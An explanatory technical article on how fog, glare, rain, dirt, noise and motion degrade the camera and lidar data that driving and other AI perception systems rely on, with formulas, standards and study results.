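# How Weather, Light, Noise and Interference Defeat AI Systems Through Their Sensors

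## When is a failure the sensor's fault and not the software's?

Sensor degradation is any loss of quality in the output of a sensor, a device that turns light, sound, radio waves or another physical quantity into data. It may last seconds, as when a car drives through a patch of fog, or years, as when a lens is scratched. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act in the physical world depend on this data. Driver-assistance systems use cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar (which does so with radio waves). Voice assistants use microphones, and aircraft automation uses probes that measure airspeed and the angle at which air meets the wing. Rain, dust, glare, wind, background noise and radio interference each degrade the output of some of these sensors, and a system can then fail even if its code has no mistakes.

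Investigators have to work out where in the system a failure began, because the remedies differ. A cleaner lens won't fix a badly trained model, and if a pedestrian left no trace in the image, training the model further won't help it detect them.

### From the scene to the decision

Suppose a car's camera faces a pedestrian at the roadside on a foggy evening. Light from the pedestrian's coat first crosses the air, where fog droplets weaken it (attenuation) and scatter stray light into the camera, reducing the contrast between coat and background. The light then passes through the windscreen and the lens, where mud can block it and condensation can blur it. Finally it reaches the transducer, the part that converts one form of energy into another. In a camera, this is the image sensor, which converts light into electric charge. Individual pixels can fail, strong light can fill them with all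 the charge they can hold, and in weak light the signal may barely exceed the sensor's own noise.

An image signal processor then turns the raw readings into a colour picture. A bug at this stage can ruin a good exposure, and a delay can make a good picture arrive too late. Only then does the picture reach the model, usually a neural network, which may overlook a plainly visible pedestrian or mistake a road sign for a car. Planning software comes last and can brake too late even when every earlier step went well.

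Lidar and radar emit their own light or radio waves, so weather weakens the signal on the way out and again on the way back. Droplets and snowflakes can also scatter some of that energy back to the sensor, an effect called backscatter, which can look like an object. Many microphones detect sound with a thin membrane, which wind shakes just as a voice does.

Most modern sensors contain software, so "sensor or software" is a loose distinction. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a study of outward-facing sensors, draws the boundary just before the neural network. It counts the image signal processor and the sensor's other built-in programs as part of the sensor, and excludes any mistake the AI model makes afterwards. This boundary is convenient because it separates what determines the data the model gets from what determines how the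 system uses them.

### Why a scratched lens and a low sun fall under different standards

In the car industry, two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover different sources of hazard. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the vocabulary volume of ISO 26262, concerns hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. As Possenti and colleagues summarise it, the standard distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, which are often confused in ordinary speech. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a system or one of its parts fail. An error is the difference between a measured or computed value and the true value. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault.

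A scratched lens illustrates the difference between a fault, an error and a failure. The scratch is the fault. When oncoming headlights flare along it, the pixels there record a brightness that does not exist in the scene, which is the error. If the lane-keeping function loses the lane marking in the flare and stops steering, that is the failure. Many scratches never cause a failure. One at the edge of the picture, in an area the software ignores, produces only errors.

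A low sun can saturate a patch of the image and hide the lane marking, even when the lens is clean and every part of the camera meets its specification. A new camera of the same type would lose the marking too. Because there is no abnormal condition, this is not a fault in the strict sense.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also called ISO 21448, covers this second case and excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers. It defines a performance insufficiency as a limit of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it. A triggering condition is a specific circumstance that sets off the system's reaction. Here, the low sun is the triggering condition, and the performance insufficiency is the camera's limited dynamic range, the ratio between the strongest and weakest light it can record at once. Models can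 have performance insufficiencies too. ISO (2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for the vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway.

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 assume that the intended function is safe and look for ways the system can depart from it. They can estimate how often a part breaks, add a check that detects the failure, and bring the car into a safe state. None of this helps against sun glare, because the sensor is still working as designed. Under ISO 21448, engineers change the design or the specification instead. They might choose a better sensor, make the function switch off in conditions it cannot handle, or hand control to the driver. They also run tests to find unknown triggering conditions.

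The two standards overlap slightly. ISO acknowledges that one could read such an insufficiency as a systematic fault, a mistake built into the design, and it lists weather and electromagnetic interference (unwanted radio or electrical energy) under both. Possenti and colleagues say the same of sensors that drift out of alignment with age. The wording may change, since ISO has marked the 2022 standard for revision, and by March 2026 a new edition of the ISO 26262 vocabulary had reached ISO's working-draft stage.

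### Five origins of bad data

Possenti and colleagues sort the ways in which camera, lidar and radar data go bad by root cause.

| Category | Example | Effect on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A lidar's laser ages and loses power | Distant objects drop out |
| Environmental | Dirt settles on a radar's cover | Echoes from one direction weaken |
| Calibration | A knock turns a radar slightly to one side | Every echo gets a wrong direction |
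| Software | A filter inside the lidar discards valid returns | A band of distances looks empty |
| Synergistic | A cracked lens lets in moisture, which condenses | Light scatters in changing patterns |

Hardware, calibration and software faults fall mainly under ISO 26262, and environmental ones under ISO 21448. Synergistic faults, which combine several causes, fall between the two standards. Possenti and colleagues knowingly call all five "faults", even fog, which is common in machine perception research but looser than ISO 26262 allows. The synergistic category is less well supported than the others because the team built its entries by pairing items from the other four lists. How often such combinations occur on real roads is an open question.

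The same team released a free toolkit that damages clean driving recordings on purpose. It contains 94 routines, 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar, and most of them come in four strengths from mild to extreme. A fault lasts for a burst of consecutive frames, and a log records its type, its strength and the random numbers behind it, so that other researchers can rebuild exactly the same damage. Some routines follow a physical formula. If a fraction *f* of a radar's antenna elements has failed, the routine lowers the gain by −20 log₁₀(1 − *f*) decibels, which comes to about 6 decibels when half of them are dead. Many of the other strengths are educated guesses. Nobody has yet calibrated them against worn or dirty hardware, and Possenti and colleagues advise users to treat results as evidence of sensitivity and not as safety figures. (Corruption benchmarks, the larger test sets of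 deliberately altered sensor data, raise a similar worry.)

### Lost information and unfamiliar input

Knowing the origin of bad data does not settle whether better software could have coped with them. A theorem from information theory, the data-processing inequality, helps here. Let *S* be the fact about the scene that the system needs, such as whether a pedestrian is in the lane. Let *Y* be the sensor output, and *Z* anything that later steps compute from *Y*. Because *Z* depends on the scene only through *Y*, the three form a chain, *S* → *Y* → *Z*, and

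*I*(*S*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *Y*).

The mutual information *I*(*S*; *Y*) measures how much knowing the sensor output *Y* reduces uncertainty about the scene *S*. No later step can add information about the scene that the sensor output lacks.

The proof is short. One can split the information that *Y* and *Z* jointly carry about *S* in two ways, and both must give the same total:

*I*(*S*; *Y*) + *I*(*S*; *Z* | *Y*) = *I*(*S*; *Z*) + *I*(*S*; *Y* | *Z*).

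The term *I*(*S*; *Z* | *Y*) is zero because *Z* adds no information about *S* once *Y* is known. The term *I*(*S*; *Y* | *Z*) cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. This argument holds only if *Z* depends on the scene through *Y* alone. A map, a second camera or the previous frame could provide other information about the scene, so anyone applying the theorem must count any such source as part of *Y*.

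When the data fit two scenes equally well, software can still guess from prior knowledge of how common each scene is. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a scene *s* given the data *y* is proportional to *P*(*y* | *s*) × *P*(*s*), where *P*(*y* | *s*) measures how well the scene explains the data and *P*(*s*) is how common such scenes are. If sun glare drives every pixel in a patch to 255, the highest value an 8-bit image can hold, an empty road and a road with a pedestrian produce the same readings. *P*(*y* | *s*) is then the same for both, so the guess depends only on *P*(*s*). If a pedestrian stands in that patch in one frame out of 1,000, the best guess is "empty road", which is right 999 times in 1,000 but misses every pedestrian. Software that fills in the glare with plausible asphalt makes the same guess, but the resulting image makes it look more convincing.

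A white-balance error tints the whole picture but removes almost no information. If it multiplies every blue value by 0.8, 200 becomes 160 and 100 becomes 80, and dividing by 0.8 restores the original values, apart from rounding. A model trained only on neutral pictures may still misread the tinted one because the input is unfamiliar. More varied training or a simple colour correction can fix that, but neither can recover the detail lost when an overexposed sensor records a whole row of pixels as 255.

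The practical test is whether an ideal observer could do the task from the same data. An ideal observer is an imaginary decision-maker that knows exactly how common each scene is and how the sensor behaves, and makes the best possible use of every reading. If even this observer would fail, the necessary information was lost before the data reached the model. Otherwise, the problem is in the model or in something after it.

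Nobody can build an ideal observer for street scenes, so engineers use stand-ins, such as a person who studies the recorded frames or a second model trained on foggy pictures. If a stand-in repeatedly does better than guessing, the information was there. Failure is much weaker evidence that it was missing, because a better observer might still find it, and people are poor readers of raw radar data anyway. The stand-in also has to receive exactly what the model received, at the same resolution and with the same compression, so what a witness saw from the pavement is not evidence about the recording. Engineers can run the test on both the raw readings and the finished picture to find out whether the image signal processor discarded the information.

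### Why wrong data are worse than missing data

In a silent failure, the sensor output is wrong but looks valid, so nothing downstream rejects it and the system keeps operating as normal. By contrast, a simple check can find missing data, such as a skipped number in the frame counter or a lidar scan with no points, and the system can then slow down or warn the driver.

The toolkit of Possenti and colleagues can imitate a crash of the program that passes on the sensor's data, which is a software failure. They call this a "silent failure", in a different sense from the one used here. For a lidar or radar, the toolkit outputs an empty frame, and for a camera it repeats the last good picture. The repeated picture is sharp and well exposed but out of date, so checks of image quality would miss it, though a check for identical frames would catch it. Another routine delivers camera frames up to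 0.8 seconds late, in which time a car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 24 metres.

A lidar scan without points can mean that the sensor is dead or that the road is clear. Software has to check which, because if it assumes the road is clear, a dead sensor goes unnoticed. Partial gaps are harder to interpret. A film of water on asphalt can prevent a working lidar from getting returns from the road surface, so a few missing points are weak evidence for or against a sensor fault.

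Misaligned sensors are particularly hard to detect because their data are well formed, each sensor looks healthy by itself, and slow drift causes no sudden, visible failure. Comparing sensors with one another catches some of these faults but can miss others. ISO gives the example of a system that reports a fault when the readings of its two temperature sensors differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors go wrong in the same way, the difference stays small and the system reports no fault.

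### Mixed causes and the need for a specification

Real failures are often partly the sensor's fault and partly the software's. *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US road-safety regulator, tested lasting damage and dirt on cameras, lidar and radar. The samples included sandblasted acrylic for cameras and lidar, and plastic panels with body filler or spruce needles for radar. Every kind of degradation affected the sensor's signal path, and road grime and improper repairs significantly reduced range and the number of returned points. The effect on the whole driver-assistance system varied far more. Sometimes a feature shut down, sometimes it performed worse, and sometimes nothing changed. According to Stowe and colleagues, this depended on how the system processed the degraded signals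 and how much redundancy it had.

Whether the sensor or the software is at fault can depend on the car's speed, as a hypothetical example shows. In a certain fog, a person studying the camera's recordings can find pedestrians up to 60 metres away, but the model finds them only up to 35 metres away. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a half-second reaction time and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres to stop. It hits a pedestrian, and the model is to blame because the recording held enough information to stop in time. At 30 metres per second, the car needs 15 + 90 = 105 metres, so even detecting the pedestrian at 60 metres would be too late. The blame could then fall on the fog and the camera, or on the planning software for driving that fast in fog.

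Whether a failure is the sensor's fault or the software's depends on what the software had to do, which requires a written specification. ISO defines intended behaviour as what the developer considers normal, given the limits of the technology, and notes that drivers may expect something else. Developers can therefore make almost any program count as "sound" by specifying it narrowly enough. For this reason, ISO 21448 treats a bad or incomplete specification as a source of hazard, and gives the example of an uncommon road sign that nobody included. For sensors, a usable specification would state the operational design domain (the conditions in which the system has to work), the distances at which the system must detect things, and what it must do when the data are no longer sufficient.

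Whether a failure is the software's fault can depend on what the specification requires. Suppose sun glare saturates the patch of a camera image where a pedestrian would appear. The patch holds no information about the pedestrian, but a large block of pixels all stuck at 255 is easy to detect. Degradation detection is the function that recognises such states and judges whether the system's own sensors are still good enough to rely on. Even an ideal observer could not tell from that patch whether anyone is in the road, but it could tell that the car should not keep its speed. A program that drives on into the glare meets a specification that requires only finding pedestrians wherever the image shows them, but it is defective under one that requires the car to be able to stop within the distance it can check.

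## How do light, fog, dust and water degrade a camera?

An image sensor is a grid of pixels. Each pixel measures how much light reaches it during a short period called the exposure. In many driving and surveillance systems, the picture then goes to an object detector, a neural network that draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The system discards every box that scores below a chosen threshold.

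A bad picture can make the detector miss an object, put the box in the wrong place or report an object that isn't there. Missed objects lower recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, and false detections lower precision, the share of its boxes that are correct. A badly misplaced box lowers both, because a box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true one well enough. Mean average precision (mAP) combines precision and recall in one score between 0 and 1.

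### Photons, electrons and noise

When a photon, the smallest unit of light, hits a pixel, it may free an electron in the silicon. The share of photons that free an electron is the sensor's quantum efficiency. The pixel stores the electrons until the exposure ends. The sensor then turns their charge into a voltage, an amplifier multiplies the voltage by a factor called the gain, and a converter rounds the result to a whole number. If 200 photons reach a pixel with a quantum efficiency of 50%, it collects about 100 electrons. A 12-bit converter that assigns its top value of 4,095 to 10,000 electrons would record them as 41.

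The count is only "about" 100 because photons arrive at random. A pixel that averages 100 electrons may collect 92 in one frame and 109 in the next, and the typical deviation is the square root of the average, here 10. Heat frees some electrons as well (dark current), and the readout circuit adds an error of its own (read noise). Independent random errors add up as squares, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

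SNR = *S* / √(*S* + *D* + *r*²),

where *S* is the number of signal electrons, *D* the number of dark-current electrons and *r* the read noise in electrons. With *D* = 0 and *r* = 3, a pixel with 100 signal electrons has an SNR of 100/√109, or about 9.6. With 4 signal electrons the SNR is 4/√13, or about 1.1, and the noise is nearly as large as the signal. Dark current grows with temperature. If a hot sensor adds 100 electrons to the brighter pixel, its SNR drops from 9.6 to 6.9.

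Buyers can compare cameras on gain, quantum efficiency and dark noise because the European Machine Vision Association (EMVA) publishes a standard for measuring them, EMVA 1288. Better electronics can improve a picture only up to a limit set by the number of photons. *Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* (2025) calculates this limit for a sensor that converts every photon and adds no read noise. Even that sensor's signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is at most the square root of the photon count, so an acceptable picture, with an SNR of 10, needs at least 100 photons per pixel, and doubling the SNR takes four times the light.

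Detectors can find objects whose individual pixels are mostly noise, because they combine many pixels. If a dark coat covers 400 pixels with an SNR of 1.1 each, their average has an SNR of about 22. Averaging helps much less with a distant pedestrian who covers only a few pixels, so detectors lose distant pedestrians first. Random noise rarely forms the shape of a person, so in the dark detectors more often miss people than report people who aren't there.

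Researchers at General Motors measured how much camera noise an object detector can tolerate (Bar-Shalom, Philipp and Kishon, 2025, *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection*). They recorded a real camera's noise with the lens covered and added matching noise to about 41,000 computer-generated pictures of traffic lights and signs. At a gain of 30 decibels, or roughly 30-fold amplification, the detector's accuracy did not change significantly. At 40 decibels, it fell for a few combinations of lens opening and object size. At 48 decibels, or about 250-fold amplification, it fell for every lens opening tested.

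That result is probably optimistic. The team trained a separate detector for each noise level, so none was tested on noise it hadn't been trained on. Noise recorded with the lens cap on also leaves out the random variation in photon arrivals, which is the main source of noise in all but the darkest pixels.

Production cars do much worse at night than those pictures suggest. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, drove three 2023 SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk in the dark. All three had camera-based automatic braking, and two also had radar. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) reports collisions in 59% of 167 trials. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. Lack of light was part of the problem. With the dummy in black,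 no street lighting and low beams, the Honda did not slow at all and the Mazda shed 30% of its speed. With high beams, the Honda shed 40% and the Mazda 68%.

When the testers put reflective strips on the dummy's limbs and joints, the Honda and the Mazda never braked, even though more light was reaching the camera. Strips placed this way help human drivers recognise a person, but Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have detected separate segments rather than a whole body.

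### Low sun and other glare

A pixel can also receive too much light. Teledyne Vision Solutions' *EMVA 1288 Overview*, a camera maker's guide to the standard, compares the pixel to a bucket that can hold only so many electrons. Once it is full, more light makes no difference to the reading. The size of the bucket and the noise in darkness together set the dynamic range, which engineers state in decibels:

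dynamic range = 20 log₁₀(capacity / dark noise).

A pixel that holds 10,000 electrons and has 2 electrons of noise covers a ratio of 5,000 to 1, or 74 decibels. Each further factor of ten adds 20 decibels. The sun and a shaded road in the same view can differ by far more than 5,000 to 1, so an ordinary camera has to sacrifice one of them. (High-dynamic-range cameras, which often combine several exposures, sacrifice less.)

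Where sunlight fills the pixels to their limit (clipping), a pedestrian leaves no trace in the image. Sunlight also reduces contrast outside the clipped area, because some of it bounces between the lens surfaces or scatters off scratches and dust, and lands all over the sensor. For example, if a road surface gives 100 electrons per pixel and a dark coat gives 20, the difference is 80% of the road's brightness. If stray light adds 300 electrons to every pixel, the counts become 400 and 320, and the difference falls to 20% of the road's brightness.

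Software can subtract an even veil and get the original 80% back, but the noise that came with the veil remains. With a read noise of 3 electrons, the difference between a coat pixel and a road pixel fell from 6.8 times its own noise to 2.9 times when the sun came out. Faint, distant objects therefore go missing even where the picture looks only washed out.

Changes in brightness also degrade the image, because the camera sets each exposure from earlier frames. In a tunnel it exposes for the dark walls, so the exit appears as a white patch that hides a car stopped just outside. As the camera emerges, the whole picture turns white until the exposure adjusts. If daylight is 1,000 times brighter than the tunnel and the camera can halve its exposure once per frame, the adjustment takes about ten frames. At 30 frames per second, that is a third of a second, during which a car at 90 km/h travels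 8 metres.

Measurements of low sun are scarce, partly because few recordings are labelled for it. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey, compared driving datasets and found that several widely used ones include night and rain, but fewer document glare. There is better evidence on bright lamps at night. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a parked car that had emergency lights on its roof, first with the lights off and then with them flashing. One open-source detector found the car with a confidence of 0.98 in a frame where the lights were off and 0.03 in a frame where they were on. The confidence of two other detectors also dipped below 0.4 while the lights were flashing.

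In a recording from a dashboard camera, the detectors' confidence rose and fell with the flashing lamp, about 1.3 times per second, and a light meter pointed at the lamp measured the same rhythm. Tracking software, which links detections from frame to frame and might have bridged the dips, did not compensate for them. Confidence fell further in the dark in a series of videos filmed as daylight faded, where one detector's lowest confidence was 0.95 in the brightest light and 0.59 in the dark. Feldman and colleagues started from crashes of Teslas into emergency vehicles, but they had no access to Tesla's own detector, so their results show a weakness in common detectors and do not establish what caused those crashes.

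Glare normally ends when the light does, but a lidar's laser can be strong enough to permanently damage a camera's pixels, according to the fault list of Possenti and colleagues.

### Fog

The standard model of fog, which goes back to the meteorologist Harald Koschmieder, combines the weakened light from the object and the stray light from the droplets in one formula for each pixel:

*I* = *J*·*t* + *A*(1 − *t*), with *t* = exp(−*βd*).

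Here *I* is the brightness the camera records, and *J* is the brightness it would record in clear air. *A* is the brightness of fog thick enough to hide everything behind it. The transmission *t* is the fraction of the object's light that gets through the fog. It depends on the distance *d* to the object, in metres, and on the extinction coefficient *β*, the rate per metre at which the fog removes light.

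Fog adds the same amount of light, *A*(1 − *t*), to two neighbouring points at the same distance, such as a coat and the wall just behind it. This added light cancels when one point's brightness is subtracted from the other's, so the difference between them is *t* times what it was in clear air. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which *t* has fallen to 5%, which is ln(20)/*β*, or about 3/*β*. For a visibility of 100 metres, *β* is about 0.03 per metre, so an object 50 metres away keeps exp(−0.03 × 50) = exp(−1.5), or about 22%, of its contrast. If the coat had a brightness of 40 in clear air, the wall 100 and the fog 200, the camera would record about 164 for the coat and 178 for the wall. Stretching the contrast back to its original level would also multiply the noise by about 4.5.

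Some researchers use a 2% limit instead of 5%, and by that measure the same fog has a visibility of 130 metres. The formula assumes that the fog is equally bright everywhere. This isn't true at night when a car's headlights are on, because they light the nearest fog most strongly, and that bright fog makes everything behind it harder to see.

Because the loss is exponential, an object can go from easy to see to invisible over a short stretch of road. A detector that needs 10% of the clear-air contrast would detect objects out to 77 metres when visibility is 100 metres, but only to 38 metres when it is 50. The car in the earlier braking example needed 50 metres to stop from 72 km/h, so at the lower visibility it would detect a stationary object too late to avoid hitting it by braking.

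*FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) applied this model to scenes from a driving simulator and tested a vehicle detector trained only on clear pictures.

| Visibility | mAP | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| about 165 m | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| about 100 m | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| about 50 m | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Recall fell by more than half and precision by much less, so fog mainly caused the detector to miss vehicles. Some of the missed vehicles were still detectable in the images. A second detector, trained on the densest fog, scored 0.65 in those conditions. Judged against that detector, much of the first one's loss came from its unfamiliarity with such images.

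Cameras that watch the sky for drones fail in a similar way. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tested ten strengths of artificial fog on the same footage. Mean average precision (mAP) fell by 96% from clear air to the thickest fog, mostly because recall and confidence dropped, and much of the decline came in the lighter half of the range. The artificial fog is always thickest at the centre of the picture, whatever the real distances, so its strengths can't be converted into metres of visibility.

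General-purpose models are more prone to inventing things. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) tested foggy photographs on five small vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. The models had to pick which of four objects was inside a red box. Their accuracy had fallen halfway to chance when visibility was 12 to 16 metres, close to the median distance of the scenes (about 14 metres, by a software estimate). At 2 metres, all five were guessing, yet four still reported average confidences of 0.6 or more. The question format was partly responsible, since this version offered no way to decline.

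Detectors did somewhat better in real fog at short range. Fadl, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset*, filled a German test hall with fog and measured the visibility as it cleared. When visibility was about 10 metres, two standard detectors still recognised a pedestrian dummy 10 metres away, with confidences of 0.83 and 0.98. By the usual definition of visibility, only about 5% of the contrast remained at that distance. The fog drifted in layers, so visibility along the camera's line of sight may have been better than the measured average. A well-lit, motionless dummy is also easy to detect.

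### Rain and dust in the air, drops and dirt on the lens

Airborne dust acts much like fog, with a brown or grey *A*, and also hides distant objects first. Falling rain adds streaks. Li, Bamminger and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Rainfall and Illumination on Automotive Sensors Detection Performance*, give typical drop diameters of 0.5 to 5 millimetres. In a camera with 1,280 pixels across a 100° field of view, like the ones in *FogDrive*, a 4-millimetre drop 5 metres away is less than half a pixel wide near the centre of the picture. If the drop falls at 8 metres per second during a 10-millisecond exposure, it leaves a faint streak about 9 pixels long that is gone in the next frame.

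The same drop is a much bigger obstacle on the glass. If it sits on a window 5 centimetres in front of a lens with a 2-millimetre opening, it completely covers the opening for a patch of the view 2.3° wide. At 20 metres, that patch is 80 centimetres across, enough to hide a pedestrian. A zone of partial blur surrounds the patch, and the two together are about 64 pixels across. The patch stays in the same part of the picture from frame to frame and affects near and far objects alike.

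Water is transparent, so a drop on a camera acts as a small, badly shaped lens. *Learning from synthetic photorealistic raindrop for single image raindrop removal* (2026) describes how drops on a lens or windscreen obstruct, deform and blur parts of the background, and notes that they vary more in shape, size and position than the mostly thin, vertical streaks of falling rain. The distortion can shift the apparent edge of a vehicle or make a headlight appear where there is none.

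In the test hall of Fadl and colleagues, rain began to impair detection of the dummy at about 30 metres. In artificial rain of 80 millimetres per hour, an extreme cloudburst, one detector recognised the dummy at 40 metres with a confidence of 0.51 but missed it at 50. The other still detected it at 50 metres, with a confidence of 0.83. The two detectors received similar images, so the difference comes from the models.

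Rain can also make a detector mislabel an object. *GSRAIN* (2026), which adds simulated rain to digital copies of real streets, found that detectors generally became less confident as the rain got heavier. However, one small detector mislabeled a nearby truck as a car, and its confidence in that label rose with the rainfall, so a confidence threshold cannot catch this kind of error.

Dirt on a lens blocks light and bends little of it. It is too close to the camera to be in focus, so it appears as dark spots with soft edges. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a test kit for robot navigation, simulates it this way. On a road, such a spot usually makes the system miss an object. In factories, where cameras measure parts to fractions of a pixel, errors in position matter more. *Outlier Detection Algorithm for Circle Fitting* (2025) reports that dust and oil on the lens or the workpiece leave dark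 spots that cause the software to find edges in the wrong place.

Condensation forms when the glass is colder than the dew point of the surrounding air, for instance when a cold car enters a warm, damp garage. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) describes the result as thin, translucent layers that lower contrast and make the picture hazy. The haze resembles fog, but it is equally strong for objects 2 metres and 200 metres away, so the fog formula does not apply. Detectors miss small and faint objects, and they draw less exact boxes around larger ones because the outlines are softer.

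### Motion blur, rolling shutter and flicker

A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves across the picture. *AdaFuse-Det* (2026), a study of detection in low light, points out that noise and blur compound each other, and that detectors designed for clean pictures handle the combination poorly. Exposures at night are long. In *DRIVE-C* (2026), a set of driving recordings, the camera's typical night exposure was 1/40 of a second.

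For a car driving straight ahead past a stationary object, the smear in pixels is roughly

*b* = *f*·*X*·*v*·*τ* / *Z*²,

where *f* is the focal length in pixels (about 537 for the camera above), *X* the object's distance to the side, *v* the car's speed, *τ* the exposure time and *Z* the distance ahead. At 72 km/h and 1/40 of a second, a pedestrian 3 metres to the side smears by about 8 pixels when 10 metres ahead, against a body width of 27 pixels. At 40 metres the smear is only half a pixel.

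Turning degrades the image of distant objects more. If the car rotates at 20° per second, the whole picture smears by about 5 pixels, while the pedestrian at 40 metres is only 7 pixels wide. Detectors then tend to miss small objects, and the boxes they draw around larger ones are stretched along the direction of motion. Levy Birkental and colleagues cite a 2024 drone-detection benchmark in which strong motion blur lowered the best model's mAP by up to 77 points out of 100, compared with 51 for torrential rain.

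Many image sensors have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the rows one after another from top to bottom, whereas a global shutter exposes them all at once. If a full pass takes 20 milliseconds, a car crossing at 15 metres per second moves 30 centimetres between the first row and the last. The delay between rows makes the car look slanted, but the slant is negligible at 20 metres because the car occupies few rows, which the camera reads within a millisecond. The larger risk comes from software that gives the whole picture a single time stamp, which can put the car up to 30 centimetres from where a lidar finds it.

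Many traffic lights, road signs and car lamps use light-emitting diodes (LEDs) that pulse too quickly for people to see the flicker. A camera in bright sun may expose for only a millisecond, and that exposure can fall entirely between two pulses. Suppose a red traffic light pulses 91 times per second and is lit for a tenth of each cycle, or 1.1 milliseconds. A 1-millisecond exposure then catches at least part of a pulse only 19% of the time.

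Using several frames doesn't necessarily help. At 30 frames per second, the camera takes a picture every 3.03 cycles of the lamp, so each frame captures almost the same point in the cycle as the one before. The lamp appears lit for about 6 frames and then dark for about 24, or 0.8 seconds. During that time, a detector may report that a traffic light is off or misread an LED speed sign whose digits are only partly lit. When the lamp reappears, a steady brake light can look like a flashing indicator. An exposure of 10 milliseconds would always catch a pulse, but in the same sunlight it would let in ten times as much light and could clip much of the picture.

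## Do lidar and radar work where cameras fail?

Lidar works in the dark, but in thick fog it can miss a pedestrian much as a camera does. Radar works in both darkness and fog, but it produces a far coarser picture, and a film of water on its cover can weaken its signal more than a kilometre of thick fog does.

### How lidar measures distance

A lidar fires a short laser pulse and times the echo. Because the light travels out and back, the distance is *R* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the delay. An echo that arrives after 333 nanoseconds comes from 50 metres away. The lidar fires in many directions to build a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of the surfaces that reflected its pulses. Most car lidars use invisible near-infrared light with a wavelength of about 905 nanometres.

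The echo has to stand out from the receiver's own noise. In simplified form, the model in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) gives its power as

*P*(*R*) = *C*·*ρ*·exp(−2*αR*) / *R*².

*P* is the received power, *R* is the distance to the target, *C* is a constant that covers the laser and the optics, and *ρ* is the target's reflectivity. The attenuation coefficient *α* is the rate per metre at which the air removes light, the same quantity as *β* in the fog formula for cameras. The exponent has a factor of 2 because the light crosses the fog twice. The *R*² term accounts for the reflected light spreading out on its way back.

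Fog with a visibility of 100 metres has an *α* of about 0.03 per metre. For a target at 50 metres, exp(−2 × 0.03 × 50) = exp(−3), so about 5% of the power remains after the fog's effect on the two-way trip. The echo also weakens with distance. Even in clear air, an echo from 50 metres has only 1/25 of the power of one from 10 metres.

In clear air, the Velodyne HDL-64, an older and widely used lidar, has a range of 120 metres for surfaces that reflect 80% of its light and 50 metres for surfaces that reflect 10%. According to the formula, this fog cuts those ranges to about 38 and 24 metres.

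Measurements agree with the formula reasonably well. Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, tested four lidars in a French fog chamber. When visibility was below 40 metres, none detected even a highly reflective target beyond 25 metres, compared with the formula's limit of about 22 metres. The targets were wet and faced the lidar squarely, which probably improved the results. These lidars are old models, but eye-safety rules limit how far makers can increase laser power. Changing the wavelength may not help much either. Bijelic and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which dense fog weakened light about equally from 600 to 1,500 nanometres.

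In rain and fog, lidar loses dark objects first. In the fog tests of *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020), the lidar detected the body of a car while its tyres and windows were still missing from the point cloud. *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle's LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation* reports a similar pattern from a Korean test road, where a car drove past square signs in artificial rain and fog. Signs covered in retroreflective film, which sends light straight back to its source, still returned most of their points out to 50 metres in all weathers. A black sheet returned no points even at 10 metres once the rain reached 20 millimetres per hour. A lidar may therefore miss a person in a dark coat even when it still detects every road sign.

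Rain of up to 20 millimetres per hour made little difference to the number of lidar points recorded on the film, aluminium and steel signs. The number fell by up to 56% in rain of 30 millimetres per hour or more, and by up to 59% in fog with a visibility of 50 metres or less. Those figures understate the loss, because in many runs the lidar recorded no points on the sign. Light rain occasionally increased the number of points. A transparent plastic sign returned more at 10 metres, apparently because the droplets on it reflected light that would otherwise have passed through.

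### False points from fog, snow, dust and exhaust

Fog also reflects some of the laser light back to the sensor. This backscatter is strongest from the nearest few metres, because that light has passed through little fog and has not spread out much. If the backscatter is stronger than the echo from a solid object farther away, the lidar records a point where there is only fog. Hahner and colleagues calculate an example in which the fog's echo is stronger than that of an object 30 metres away.

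The false points form a ring around the sensor, with gaps wherever something solid stands close enough to return a stronger echo. In one foggy scene that Hahner and colleagues examined, a hill rose on the left of the road, and the false points appeared only on the right, where the space was open.

Many lidars can record more than one echo per pulse, and the measured distance depends on which echo is used. Suppose fog 4 metres away returns an echo of 10 units, a pedestrian at 30 metres returns 6, and the receiver ignores anything below 2. The "strongest return" setting puts the point at 4 metres, and the "last return" setting puts it at 30. If thicker fog weakens the pedestrian's echo to 1 unit, both settings give 4 metres.

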